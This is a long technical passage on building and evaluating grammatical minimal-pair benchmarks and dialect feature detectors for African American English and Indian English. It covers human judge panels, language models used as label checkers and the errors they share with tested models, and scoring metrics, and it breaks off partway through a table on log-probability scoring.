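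Having new judges rate the same pair helps to show whether disagreement is due to chance or a real division between judges. For BLiMP-RO, two separate groups judged ten pairs about doubled pronouns and agreed with the labels 97.2 and 93.0 percent of the time. The correlation between the groups across pairs was 0.61. For five pairs about nouns formed from verbs, it was 0.94, although five pairs are too few to draw a firm conclusion. If a pair's label gets low support from both groups, more careful judges are unlikely to raise that support.

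### How a majority can erase a minority's grammar

Disagreement between dialects needs different treatment because adding more judges doesn't resolve it. Warstadt and colleagues note that some speakers accept "Suzy don't lie", which BLiMP's rules would mark as unacceptable. They describe BLiMP as a test of mainstream English, so it would be a mistake to treat its labels as facts about English in general.

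Suppose a panel of 20 judges, three of whom speak AAE, chooses between "He is on the five dollar bill" and "He on the five dollar bill". If those three choose the AAE sentence and the other 17 choose the mainstream one, the mainstream sentence wins with a support of 0.85. That is close to BLiMP's average of 88.6 percent, so the result would not look suspicious. With 200 judges and the same mix of speakers, support would still be 0.85, and the researcher would be even more confident in a label that is wrong for AAE.

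A general panel can also cause correct pairs to be deleted from a benchmark meant for AAE. Take the pair "He on the five dollar bill" and "I on the five dollar bill". An AAE speaker should prefer "He on", because AAE speakers don't drop "am". Someone who doesn't know AAE would see a missing verb in both sentences and more or less guess. If most judges don't know AAE, support for the correct label could easily fall to about half, and the pair might be deleted under JBLiMP's rule.

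Common quality checks can make this worse. Taktasheva and colleagues combined votes with the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's reliability from the pattern of answers and weights their votes accordingly. This works well against people who click at random, but three AAE speakers who consistently disagree with seventeen others could look unreliable and have their votes count for less. An attention check that treated "Suzy don't lie" as an obvious error would exclude them.

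For a dialect benchmark, the judges of acceptability should speak that dialect, and the instructions should name it. Otherwise, AAE speakers who also use mainstream English may choose "He is" because formal language seems appropriate for a test. If the panel is mixed, the researcher should record each judge's background and report support separately for each group. Offering "both are correct" as an answer, as the Romanian team did for its larger set, also helps because it lets an AAE speaker accept "He on the five dollar bill" without rejecting "He is on the five dollar bill".

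## Checking the labels with language models

Judges who speak the right language variety are hard to find, and a large benchmark needs a lot of their time. BLiMP has 67,000 pairs, and its crowd workers earned five cents per judgment, so 20 judgments for every pair would cost about $67,000. A language model could check all the pairs in a few thousand requests.

A language model used to check labels may have been trained on much the same text as the models that the benchmark will test, so it may make the same mistakes. If both give a low probability to a rare word that speakers prefer, the checker will reject the pair, and a researcher who trusts it will delete a question that the tested model would have got wrong. The checker can also accept a label that speakers reject, because its probabilities favor the same forms that the benchmark authors consider correct.

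### Models compared with panels of people

Tang and Qu tested both possibilities on 348 BLiMP pairs and 1,693 pairs from the Quebec French benchmark QFrBLiMP, for which every human judgment is public. They call a label "not supported" if at most half of the judges chose the intended sentence, which was the case for 19 of the English pairs and 112 of the French ones.

Three models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna, checked every pair in two ways:

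- **Forced choice:** The model received the human judges' instruction and chose one sentence of each pair. It flagged a pair if it chose the unintended sentence.
- **Rating:** The model rated each sentence from 1 to 5 without seeing the other sentence of the pair in the same request. It flagged a pair if the intended sentence did not get the higher rating, so ties counted as flags.

The seventh checker was a majority vote of the three forced-choice checkers. To compare the checkers with people, Tang and Qu shuffled each pair's judges 1,000 times. Each time, they took the first judge, the first three and the first five as panels, and used the remaining judges to decide which labels were unsupported. They pre-registered the study, fixing the measures and the criteria for success before seeing any output.

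These are the results for BLiMP:

| Checker | Agreement with the remaining judges | Unsupported labels found | Flags that were right | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 86.9% | 47% | 16% | 0.24 |
| Three judges | 91.9% | 46% | 26% | 0.33 |
| Five judges | 93.4% | 44% | 32% | 0.37 |
| Single models, forced choice | 93.7–95.3% | 9–20% | 21–36% | 0.15–0.22 |
| Single models, rating | 81.2–90.1% | 38–52% | 9–19% | 0.15–0.25 |

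The forced-choice models agreed with the majority more often than five people did, yet they found far fewer of the unsupported labels than one person. This is possible because most labels are right. Here is an invented example with 100 pairs, five of which have unsupported labels:

| Checker | Unsupported labels found (of 5) | Good labels wrongly flagged (of 95) | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
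| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 95% |
| Model | 1 | 2 | 94% |
| One person | 2 | 10 | 87% |

Let *p* be the share of unsupported labels, *r* the share of those that the checker finds, and *f* the share of good labels that it wrongly flags. Its agreement with the majority is

$$A = pr + (1-p)(1-f)$$

When *p* is 0.05, finding every unsupported label instead of none raises agreement by only five points, but wrongly flagging a tenth of the good labels lowers it by 9.5 points. Agreement therefore mostly measures how rarely a checker flags a label.

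The single judge found 47 percent of the unsupported labels, slightly fewer than the half that flipping a coin for every pair would find. The F1 score is a fairer comparison because it also counts false alarms. By that measure, the best model checker, Gemini with ratings, was slightly better than one judge on BLiMP and worse than three judges. The forced-choice models did better on the French pairs, finding 38 to 46 percent of the unsupported labels, but no checker matched three judges. Showing the models the intended label and asking whether native speakers would agree with it didn't help much.

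The BLiMP comparison is uncertain because it includes only 19 unsupported labels. Tang and Qu's criterion required the best model checker to score clearly below three judges. Its F1 was 0.077 lower, but the 95 percent interval ran from 0.304 lower to 0.150 higher, so they recorded a "weak pass". The evidence is stronger under a looser definition that counts any label with less than 75 percent support as doubtful. Under that definition, all the forced-choice checkers scored clearly below three judges in both languages.

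### What happens when researchers delete the flagged pairs

In a second pre-registered phase, Tang and Qu scored ten open models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on the same pairs, using sentence probabilities. The main filter was Gemini with ratings, the best checker from the first phase.

Among the pairs that people supported, the ten models' accuracy was on average 18.9 points lower on those the filter had flagged than on the rest (95 percent interval 15.8 to 22.1). All ten models were less accurate on flagged pairs, whichever of the seven checkers flagged them. Deleting every pair the main filter flagged raised scores by 5.6 points more than deleting the same number of pairs at random.

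All seven checkers flagged a French pair about a painter who makes good use of oil, acrylic and watercolour. The intended sentence uses "matériaux" ("materials") for these, and the other uses "médiums". Eleven of the twelve native judges chose "matériaux", but eight of the ten tested models preferred "médiums". Deleting this pair would hide a case where the models' French differs from that of Quebec speakers.

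Most of the evidence is French, because 341 of the 364 supported pairs that the main filter flagged come from QFrBLiMP. The filter removed 426 pairs from that benchmark, a quarter of the total. Only 85 of those had unsupported labels, and another 27 pairs with unsupported labels remained. The models' average accuracy was 81.9 percent on the full French set, 84.4 percent after removing the 112 pairs that people had rejected, and 87.8 percent after applying the model filter instead. The model filter removed nearly four times as many pairs as people did, which may account for some of the difference. On BLiMP, where the model filter removed only 31 pairs, the two filters gave the same average score.

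Any judge might object more often to pairs that are hard for models, so Tang and Qu repeated the comparison with human flags. Pairs that one person flagged but most of the remaining judges supported were 13.7 points harder than the rest. With three people flagging, the difference was 21.7 points, about the same as with the models' ratings. Forced-choice models flagged about as many pairs as three people did, but the pairs they flagged were 5.8 to 10.5 points harder than those the three people flagged. This suggests that models share a preference, at least for forced choice.

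Tang and Qu ran a third test on the Dutch benchmark BLiMP-NL, using the same models, main filter and criteria. Flagged pairs were 13.4 points harder, and deleting them raised scores by 1.6 points more than deleting pairs at random. But the difference between model flags and human flags was mostly too small to be conclusive, and the human and model filters again gave nearly the same average score.

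The study is correlational, so it doesn't show that similar training text causes the shared errors. It also doesn't cover larger or closed models, which might make fewer mistakes on the flagged pairs. No filter reversed the order of more than two of the 45 pairings of the ten models. People could therefore use the filtered benchmark to rank models without much harm, but it is misleading as a measure of how close a model is to native speakers.

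### The argument for model judges

Earlier work raised doubts about whether language models used as judges could recognise bad grammar at all. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) gave three OpenAI models 80 sentences, half of them ungrammatical, and asked ten times per sentence whether it was grammatically correct. The models answered "yes" 74.7 percent of the time and were right 57 percent of the time. Their answers to the same sentence also changed between repetitions.

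Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) replied in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* that the comparison with people was unfair, because people had pressed one of two keys while the models could answer freely. When given the same two options, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 matched the intended labels more often than the human participants did.

Hu and colleagues also argued that many of the human "errors" were real differences between speakers. For instance, 43 percent of participants accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which Dentella and colleagues had labelled ungrammatical. Some participants accepted "themselves" as a singular pronoun, which is normal for many speakers.

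In *Reply to Hu et al*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) objected to how Hu and colleagues had scored the models' replies. The models were supposed to answer "C" for correct or "N" for incorrect. One reply continued with a new sentence about meeting John and Karen and ended in "C", and Hu and colleagues counted it as right. The objection is fair, but Leivada and colleagues give only this one example, so it is unclear how much the problem affected the result. They also objected to Hu and colleagues' other test, which compared the probabilities of paired sentences, because preferring one sentence of a pair is different from judging a sentence by itself.

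These models are long out of date, and newer ones follow such instructions much better. But matching the intended labels more often than people do can also be a drawback in a label checker. A checker that always rejected "Gary still perhaps drives to work" would agree perfectly with Dentella and colleagues' labels, but researchers using it wouldn't learn that 43 percent of people accept such sentences.

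### Tests for replacing an annotator

A researcher can test whether a model is a reasonable substitute for a human judge on a particular task. In the procedure that Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) proposed in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, at least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. The researcher then takes these steps:

1. Leave out one person, and compare that person's labels and the model's labels with those of everyone else.
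2. Calculate how often the model agrees with the others at least as well as the person does ($\rho^f$), and how often the person does at least as well as the model ($\rho^h$). Ties count for both.
3. Test whether $\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon$. The allowance ε reflects the model's lower cost, and is usually 0.1 if the people are crowd workers and 0.2 if they are experts.
4. Repeat for each person. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

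Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets. With a basic prompt, at least one model passed on eight of the datasets. Adding four worked examples to the prompt raised that number to nine.

The basic version is a poor test for benchmark labels because a program that approves every BLiMP label without reading the sentences would pass it. By Tang and Qu's figures, a single judge wrongly rejects a good label in roughly 10 percent of pairs and correctly rejects a bad one in under 3 percent. The program would therefore beat the judge more often than it lost, and tie on all other pairs.

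Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest giving rare labels more weight, so that the good and bad labels count equally overall. The judge would then gain from finding 47 percent of the bad labels and lose from wrongly rejecting about 11 percent of the good ones. The program would fall behind by roughly

$$\frac{0.47 - 0.11}{2} = 0.18$$

which is more than the 0.1 allowed for crowd workers, so it would fail. Anyone using the test on minimal pairs should use this weighted version.

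The test also needs the same people to label all the items, which crowd workers rarely do. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) removed this requirement in *AltRA-Test*. Their test repeatedly draws a few human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label and measures how much disagreement among the labels rises. By default, the model passes if disagreement rises by no more than a tenth. They tested 18 models on 20 datasets, and the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 95 with the best prompt for each.

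Omar and colleagues warn that a model can pass the test while disagreeing with a small group of annotators, and suggest running the test separately for each group. For a panel that includes a few AAE speakers, this would mean testing the model against those speakers alone. But neither test measures whether the model's errors match those of the models being evaluated, so a checker could pass and still make a benchmark easier.

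Using several models doesn't make their errors independent. Tang and Qu's three-model panel found only 11 percent of BLiMP's unsupported labels. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. More accurate models shared more errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of model judge, so passing items from one to the other gained little.

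### Letting the model choose what people check

A model can still save work by choosing which pairs people should read. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) makes the general point that a model can be useful in evaluation without agreeing closely with people, as long as the human ratings remain the target. For minimal pairs, a workable procedure would be:

1. Have a model rate every sentence separately. On BLiMP this finds more unsupported labels than forced choice, and a false alarm costs only some reading time if a person checks it.
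2. Mix the flagged pairs with a random sample of the unflagged ones, and record what share of the unflagged pairs the sample contains.
3. Give the mixture to at least three speakers of the variety, without the model's verdicts.
4. Delete or relabel a pair only if people reject its label.
5. Report what share of the rejected labels the model had flagged, and publish the individual judgments.

Tang and Qu recommend sending flagged pairs to people, using several judges, and reporting how many rejected labels the model finds. Hiding the verdict from them matters because people tend to defer to a label they have already seen, according to research summarised in *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026).

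The random sample shows what the model missed. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes a method for combining human and model labels that stays valid however biased the model is, as long as every item has a known, nonzero chance of being labeled by a person. Checking only the flagged pairs breaks this condition because the other pairs have no chance of being checked.

On QFrBLiMP, people would read the 426 flagged pairs and find 85 unsupported labels. They would also read, say, a fifth of the 1,267 unflagged pairs, or 253. The model missed 27 unsupported labels, so this sample would contain about five of them, which suggests about 25 misses overall. The researcher would estimate that the model had found 85 of 110 unsupported labels, or 77 percent, close to the true 76 percent. People would read 679 pairs instead of 1,693. The estimate is rough, because finding only three misses in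 the sample would raise it to 85 percent.

The example assumes that the people reading the pairs reach the same verdicts as the full panel of twelve, but three judges often won't. In Tang and Qu's data, panels of three found only about half of the unsupported labels, probably because many of those pairs divide speakers almost evenly. More people should therefore judge the pairs that split the first three judges.

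Using language models as judges may save the least human work in languages where human judges are hardest to find. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) compared model judges with native speakers of Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken mainly in Russia. Their ratings of text for its use of Bashkir had a correlation of only 0.162, which was not statistically significant. The model judges rated a small GPT-2 model slightly above a much larger Russian model, while the native speakers preferred the larger model by a wide margin.

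All of Tang and Qu's evidence concerns acceptability. No one has tested whether a model checker would make the same kinds of mistakes with labels for the presence of a feature. The checker would need to apply a definition, which may be easier than predicting what speakers accept. But the models that De Timmerman and colleagues tested produced many false positives, such as labeling "we was" as a zero copula.

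A checker that made the same mistake on "He was on the five dollar" would reject a correct negative. Deleting that sentence would remove one of the closest to the seed, and a similar model would no longer be tested on an example it might well have got wrong. A CGEdit collection has only 810 sentences, so it is safer to have a second linguist read them all and to use the model, if at all, to flag labels for both linguists to recheck.

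## Training a feature detector on the set and testing it

Researchers can train a detector on a labelled contrast set and then test the detector on ordinary speech, or they can use the set itself as a test. Masis and colleagues trained on their sets and tested on natural corpora, so their scores measure detection in interviews and conversations rather than in contrast-set sentences like "He on the last five".

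### One encoder, one output per feature

For each feature *f*, the detector estimates the probability that an utterance *x* contains it. The main part of the detector is BERT, which serves as an encoder: it turns the utterance into a list of numbers, *h(x)*. Each feature then has its own small output, called a head, which consists of a list of weights $w_f$ and a constant $b_f$:

$$P(f \text{ present} \mid x) = \sigma(w_f \cdot h(x) + b_f)$$

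The function σ converts any score into a number between 0 and 1. The AAE detector has 17 heads, so it returns 17 probabilities for "She be telling people she eight". The probabilities for habitual "be" and the zero copula can both be high.

Training adjusts the encoder as well as the heads, so sentences written for one feature can affect how well the detector finds another. Masis and colleagues suggest this as one reason their detectors did better on AAE, where the training sentences covered 17 features, than on Indian English, where they covered ten.

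The design comes from Demszky and colleagues, who also tried a version with a single output. Its input was the name of the feature followed by the sentence, for example "article omission" and then "Chair is black". Trained on their hand-written pairs, this version had an average ROC-AUC of 0.783, compared with 0.848 for the version with a separate head for each feature.

### The set as a test

A contrast set is a fair test only for a model that hasn't trained on it. Holding back a few sentences from each set isn't enough, because sentences in a set can be nearly identical, such as "He on the five" and "He on the last five". With five seeds per feature, a researcher could train on the sets from four seeds, test on the fifth, and repeat until every set had been the test once. A general-purpose language model needs no such training, so all 135 sets could be used to test it, though they are public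 and may be in its training data.

Gardner and colleagues score such tests by contrast consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets every member right. Suppose a detector is right on 90 percent of sentences and its errors are independent of each other. Its consistency on sets of six is then

$$0.9^6 \approx 0.53$$

Errors are often not independent, however. At 90 percent accuracy, consistency could be as high as 90 percent, if all the errors fell in a tenth of the sets, or as low as 40 percent, if no set contained more than one error. Three of Gardner and colleagues' tasks, each with one edited version per original, show how much this can vary:

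| Task | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on edited versions | Expected consistency if errors were independent | Actual consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? | 93.8% | 84.2% | 79.0% | 77.8% |
| Does a statement support a claim? | 90.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% | 78.8% |
| Which word does a phrase modify? | 64.7% | 46.0% | 29.8% | 17.3% |

In the first two tasks, the errors were distributed about as expected by chance. In the third task, parsing, consistency was far below the expected value because the parser mostly gave the same answer to both versions.

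Errors can also cluster. BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions, averages nearly six members per set, about the same as CGEdit. The model got 71.1 percent of the edited questions right. If its errors had been independent, its consistency would have been roughly 17 percent, but it was 59.0 percent.

Consistency is useful because a detector can't raise it by favoring one label. A detector that marks every sentence positive labels half of a CGEdit set correctly, but its consistency is zero.

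### Measuring detection when the feature is rare

Accuracy, like raw agreement between labellers, is a poor measure on real speech because most utterances don't contain the feature. Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, used a parser and hand-written rules to detect seven AAE features. They report accuracies of 0.96 to 1.00 on about 500 hand-labelled CORAAL sentences, including 0.99 for habitual "be". But their detector found habitual "be" in only about 30 of every 10,000 CORAAL sentences. If the labelled sample was similar, it contained one or two cases, and a program that never flagged anything would have been more than 99 percent accurate.

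Precision and recall avoid this problem because they ignore the utterances that the detector correctly leaves alone. Precision is the share of flagged utterances that contain the feature. Recall is the share of utterances with the feature that the detector flags. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

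For example, 30 of the 100 stretches of conversation that De Timmerman and colleagues studied contained a zero copula. The classifier released by Masis and colleagues found 21 of them and wrongly flagged eight others. Its precision was 0.72 (21/29), its recall was 0.70 (21/30), and its F1 was 0.71.

These measures depend on a cut-off, because someone has to decide how high a probability must be to count as a detection. Other measures use only the order in which the detector ranks the utterances. Suppose it ranks ten utterances, and the two that contain the feature come second and fifth:

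- **ROC-AUC** is the chance that a random positive ranks above a random negative. There are 2 × 8 = 16 such pairs, and the positive ranks higher in 12 of them, so ROC-AUC is 0.75.
- **Average precision** takes the precision at the rank of each positive and averages the results. It is ½ at rank two and ⅖ at rank five, so the average is 0.45.
- **Precision at *k*** is the share of positives among the first *k* utterances. At five it is 0.4. Masis and colleagues use precision at 100.

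ROC-AUC can stay high when a feature is rare, while the other two measures fall. The zero copula in Indian English is an extreme case, occurring in only 0.37 percent of Lange's 19,059 utterances. The CGEdit detector had a ROC-AUC of 73.8 percent on this feature, compared with 50 percent for guessing. At that score, an utterance with a missing copula ranks, on average, below about a quarter of the utterances without one, or roughly 5,000. Only 3 percent of the detector's 100 top-ranked utterances had a missing copula.

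A detector that looks excellent on a balanced set can have the same problem. Suppose it finds 90 percent of the positives and wrongly flags 10 percent of the negatives. Its precision is 90 percent if half the utterances contain the feature. If only 0.37 percent do, it is

$$\frac{0.0037 \times 0.9}{0.0037 \times 0.9 + 0.9963 \times 0.1} \approx 0.03$$

### The 2022 experiment

Masis and colleagues tested detectors for ten Indian English features and 17 AAE features on the three corpora that supplied the n-grams. For Indian English, they could use Lange's labels. The two AAE corpora had no labels, so the researchers read the 100 highest-ranked utterances for each feature in each corpus and calculated precision at 100. They therefore couldn't measure how many instances the AAE detectors missed.

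They compared CGEdit with three other ways of getting negatives for the same five seeds. The hand-written negatives are mainstream American English versions of the seeds with a similar meaning, such as "He is on the five dollar bill".

A program makes the shuffled negatives by cutting each seed into consecutive n-grams of a random length and reordering them, until it has three different results per seed. Nobody checks them, and some will be mislabeled. "The five he on dollar bill" is supposed to be a negative, but "he" still comes directly before "on". The problem is worse for features marked by a particular word, because shuffling "We are feeling tired now itself" always leaves "itself" in the sentence.

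For the random negatives, a program picks five corpus utterances per seed and labels them all as lacking the feature, without checking them. These labels are usually right for rare features. In Lange's data, 25 random utterances have about a 9 percent chance of including a missing copula, but about a 65 percent chance of including an invariant tag, as in "both works same hours, isn't it?" Even when the labels are right, most of these utterances are nothing like the seeds, so they do little to show where the label changes.

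The table gives the number of training sentences per feature and the average scores in percent:

| Source of the added sentences | Positives / negatives | Indian English: ROC-AUC | Indian English: average precision | Indian English: precision at 100 | CORAAL: precision at 100 | Slave narratives: precision at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 5 / 15 | 68.9 | 12.6 | 16.9 | – | – |
| Random | 5 / 25 | 74.9 | 15.2 | 17.9 | – | – |
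| Hand-written | 5 / 5 | 86.8 | 25.8 | 31.6 | 57.9 | 58.7 |
| Random and hand-written | 5 / 30 | 76.3 | 20.0 | 24.3 | – | – |
| CGEdit | 15 / 15 | 84.9 | 27.5 | 32.5 | 67.4 | 68.0 |
| Hand-written and CGEdit | 15 / 20 | 88.8 | 29.3 | 35.7 | 64.9 | 74.4 |

CGEdit beat hand-written negatives by more than nine points on both AAE corpora. On Indian English, it gained less than one point in precision at 100 and had a lower ROC-AUC. The gain came from a single feature, the invariant tag, where precision at 100 rose from 39 to 62. On the other nine features, hand-written negatives were slightly better on average, at 30.8 against 29.2. The tag result is unstable, with a standard deviation of 25.5 points over three training runs.

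Combining the two sources gave the best results on Indian English and the slave narratives. On CORAAL, the combination did slightly worse than CGEdit alone.

The CGEdit detectors were also trained on three times as many sentences as the hand-written ones. Masis and colleagues argue that the extra data can't explain the gains, because adding random utterances to the hand-written negatives made the detectors worse. This control is unconvincing because it only tests adding 25 poor negatives, while CGEdit adds ten new positives as well as better negatives. A fairer comparison would use 15 hand-written positives and 15 hand-written negatives per feature. The result is still useful for a linguist with little time, since filtering CGEdit's candidates takes less than a minute per seed.

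### Which features improved

The AAE averages hide large differences between features. These are some of the precision-at-100 scores, in percent:

| Feature | CORAAL: hand-written | CORAAL: CGEdit | CORAAL: both | Narratives: hand-written | Narratives: CGEdit | Narratives: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero possessive ("my grandmama house") | 30 | 71 | 88 | 11 | 42 | 26 |
| Zero plural ("four or five month") | 17 | 62 | 59 | 24 | 70 | 96 |
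| "Is" or "was" with a plural subject | 63 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Zero copula | 89 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Habitual "be" | 100 | 100 | 100 | 78 | 99 | 97 |
| Negative concord ("I ain't doing nothing wrong") | 100 | 96 | 77 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Double object ("I got me my own car") | 50 | 30 | 18 | 36 | 28 | 20 |
| "Finna" | 35 | 35 | 35 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first three features account for about three quarters of CGEdit's net gain on CORAAL. Masis and colleagues don't explain why these improved so much. The "-s" can be missing from almost any noun, so five hand-written pairs may cover too few contexts, and the swapped sentences add more.

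Detection of the double-object construction got worse in both corpora, and worse again with the combined training set. Masis and colleagues note that features whose parts can be far apart are generally harder to detect. Here the detector has to connect "me" with the subject, because "She got me my own car" is ordinary English. Swapping three words at a time probably produces few examples from which the detector can learn this connection.

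The scores for "finna" look poor, but they are the highest possible, because a keyword search found the word only 35 times in CORAAL and never in the slave narratives. Scores for other rare features may be limited in the same way. All the detectors scored between 4 and 14 for double modals such as "might could", but nobody counted the instances in the corpora, so the highest possible score is unknown.

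With common features, by contrast, a detector can fill its top 100 with correct instances and still miss most of the others. Dunlap and McCoy's rules found a zero copula in about 3.5 percent of CORAAL sentences, or thousands of instances. That rate is nearly ten times the rate in Lange's Indian English data, which is one reason the same method could score 100 on zero copulas in CORAAL and 3 on those in Indian English.

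### Repeating earlier sociolinguistic studies

Masis and colleagues also checked whether automatic counts reproduced the results of three studies of CORAAL that relied on manual annotation. They used the detector trained on hand-written and CGEdit sentences, and counted its positive predictions for each speaker.

Koenecke and colleagues had found that speakers in Rochester, New York, used the fewest AAE features, followed by those in Washington and then Princeville, North Carolina. The automatic counts gave the same order. The result for gender is unclear, because Masis and colleagues report lower use among men in their main text but higher use in a figure caption.

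Cukor-Avila and Balcazar had found large differences between speakers of the same age. The automatic counts also varied at least as much within age groups as between them.

Grieser had found that older speakers and those of higher socioeconomic status used fewer features, and that men used slightly more than women. The detector's results matched the findings on age and status, but they matched the finding on gender only with all 17 features or the whole of CORAAL. On the features and interviews that Grieser had studied, the detector counted slightly fewer features for men. Masis and colleagues suggest that the smaller sample skewed the result, but detector errors could also have caused the difference.

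Counting positive answers tends to make groups look more alike. If a share π of utterances contains a feature, and the detector has recall *r* and wrongly flags a share *f* of the other utterances, the expected count is

$$\pi r + (1 - \pi) f$$

Suppose one group uses the feature in 1 percent of utterances and another in 2 percent. A detector with 70 percent recall that also wrongly flags 1 percent of the utterances without the feature would flag 1.7 percent of the first group's utterances and 2.4 percent of the second's. The second group still ranks higher, but its measured rate is only 1.4 times the first group's instead of twice. If the error rates differ between the groups, even the ranking can be wrong. Masis and colleagues tried two standard ways to improve the frequency estimates in early experiments, but neither helped much.

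### Language models as detectors

A language model can look for a feature without any training sentences if the prompt defines it. De Timmerman and colleagues made the most informative comparison so far, using 100 conversation segments of five turns each. They counted a segment as positive for a feature if any turn contained it, which gave between 11 and 30 positive segments for each of the five features.

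They asked each language model about one feature at a time and took the majority of five answers. They tried a standard prompt and one that the model wrote for itself, after being told that it had been flagging too much. These are the averages over the five features:

| Detector | Prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | Standard | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
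| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | Self-written | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning | Standard | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning | Self-written | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Standard | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Self-written | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Classifier of Masis and colleagues | None | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

With the standard prompt, the language models found nearly every instance but also flagged many segments that didn't contain the feature. The classifier wrongly flagged fewer segments than most of them but missed more instances. The difference is clearest for verbs without the third-person "-s" (as in "when he come down here"), which occurred in 14 segments. With the standard prompt, GPT-4.1 mini found all 14 but wrongly flagged 47 others. The classifier found six and wrongly flagged two. Gemini with reasoning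 and its own prompt found all 14 and wrongly flagged three.

According to the documentation that Masis and colleagues published with the classifier, it was trained on the combined hand-written and CGEdit sentences. De Timmerman and colleagues describe it as fine-tuned on CORAAL data, which could suggest instead that it was trained on labelled interviews. The training data included only about 35 sentences per feature, so the classifier may well have missed instances that didn't resemble any of them.

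Its results also show how little precision at 100 reveals about recall:

| Feature | Precision at 100 on CORAAL | Precision on the segments | Recall on the segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual "be" | 100% | 92% | 92% |
| Zero copula | 100% | 72% | 70% |
| "Is" or "was" with a plural subject | 100% | 77% | 71% |
| Missing third-person "-s" | 98% | 75% | 43% |

The comparison has some weaknesses. The classifier judged one sentence at a time, while the language models could read all five turns. One linguist, who had expertise in AAE grammar but did not speak AAE, labelled everything, and nobody checked the labels. Some of the "false alarms" could be instances the linguist missed. The samples are also small. For example, Gemini's perfect score on habitual "be" with the standard prompt is based on 12 positive segments.

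The language models were smaller versions of their companies' flagship models and dated from April 2025. Current models would very likely do better. The classifier is still useful for very large collections because it checks a segment for all its features in one pass, while the prompting method took 25 model calls to check one segment for five features.

Older language models did worse against specialised detectors. Porwal, Rozet and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of LLM as a grammatical feature tagger for African American English*, tested GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 8B on single sentences. GPT-4o-mini, the better of the two, had an F1 for habitual "be" of 0.67 with no examples in the prompt and 0.74 with a few, compared with 0.92 for a smaller model trained for the task. The trained model had an advantage because most of its positive training sentences were artificial and it was tested on more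 of the same kind.

For multiple negation, adding examples lowered GPT-4o-mini's F1 from 0.95 to 0.82, while hand-written rules scored 0.99. Porwal and colleagues also found that the models mistook other nonstandard forms for multiple negation, such as a single negative word like "ain't" or a different AAE feature like "we was". The order of sentences also affected the results, because the researchers sent them in batches and the answer to one could influence the next.

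*Finding A Voice* (Finch, Paek and colleagues, 2025) reports better results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 91 percent accurate and GPT-4o was 86 percent accurate on more than 30 AAE features. However, the test used 90 labelled examples from published descriptions of AAE. Such examples are usually clear, and testing on them can't show how often a model would wrongly detect a feature in ordinary conversation.

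False alarms matter less if a person will read everything the model flags. Míguez-Rego (2026), in *Large language models as first-pass filters for corpus annotation*, recommends F2 for this purpose, a version of F1 that gives recall more weight:

$$F_2 = \frac{5 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{4 \times \text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Claude 4.5 Opus scored 0.944 on this measure when sorting uses of the Galician word *pobo* by meaning. It found every relevant use, so its precision must have been about 0.77.

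The choice of measure can change which detector looks better. On De Timmerman and colleagues' zero copulas, Gemini without reasoning had a lower F1 than the classifier with the standard prompt (0.59 against 0.71) but a higher F2 (0.73 against 0.70). Gemini with reasoning scored higher than both on both measures. Of the other two, Gemini without reasoning is the better choice for a linguist who plans to read every flagged passage, and the classifier is better for one who only wants to count the flags.

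## Scoring sentence pairs by probability or from hidden states

Researchers who want to know what a language model has already learned about grammar usually use BLiMP's method, which counts a minimal pair as right if the model gives the intended sentence the higher probability. They do this rather than train a detector on labelled sentences or give a chatbot a prompt that defines the grammatical feature.

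### Adding up log-probabilities

A language model gives each subtoken $t_i$ a probability that depends on the subtokens before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of the sentence. The product is usually tiny, so researchers add the logarithms instead:

$$\log P(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})$$

For the pair "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim", suppose a model gives "annoy" a probability of 0.002 after "The cats" and "annoys" a probability of 0.0001, and gives every other word the same probability in both sentences. The first sentence is then 20 times as probable, so its log-probability is about 3.0 higher and the model is scored as correct on the pair.

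This is harder when one sentence is longer, because every extra subtoken multiplies the total by a number below 1. Here are invented figures for the running example:

| Subtoken | Share of all text | Probability in "He is on the five dollar bill" | Probability in "He on the five dollar bill" |
|---|---|---|---|
| He | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| is | 0.01 | 0.05 | – |
| on | 0.006 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| the | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
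| five | 0.0002 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| dollar | 0.00003 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| bill | 0.00005 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

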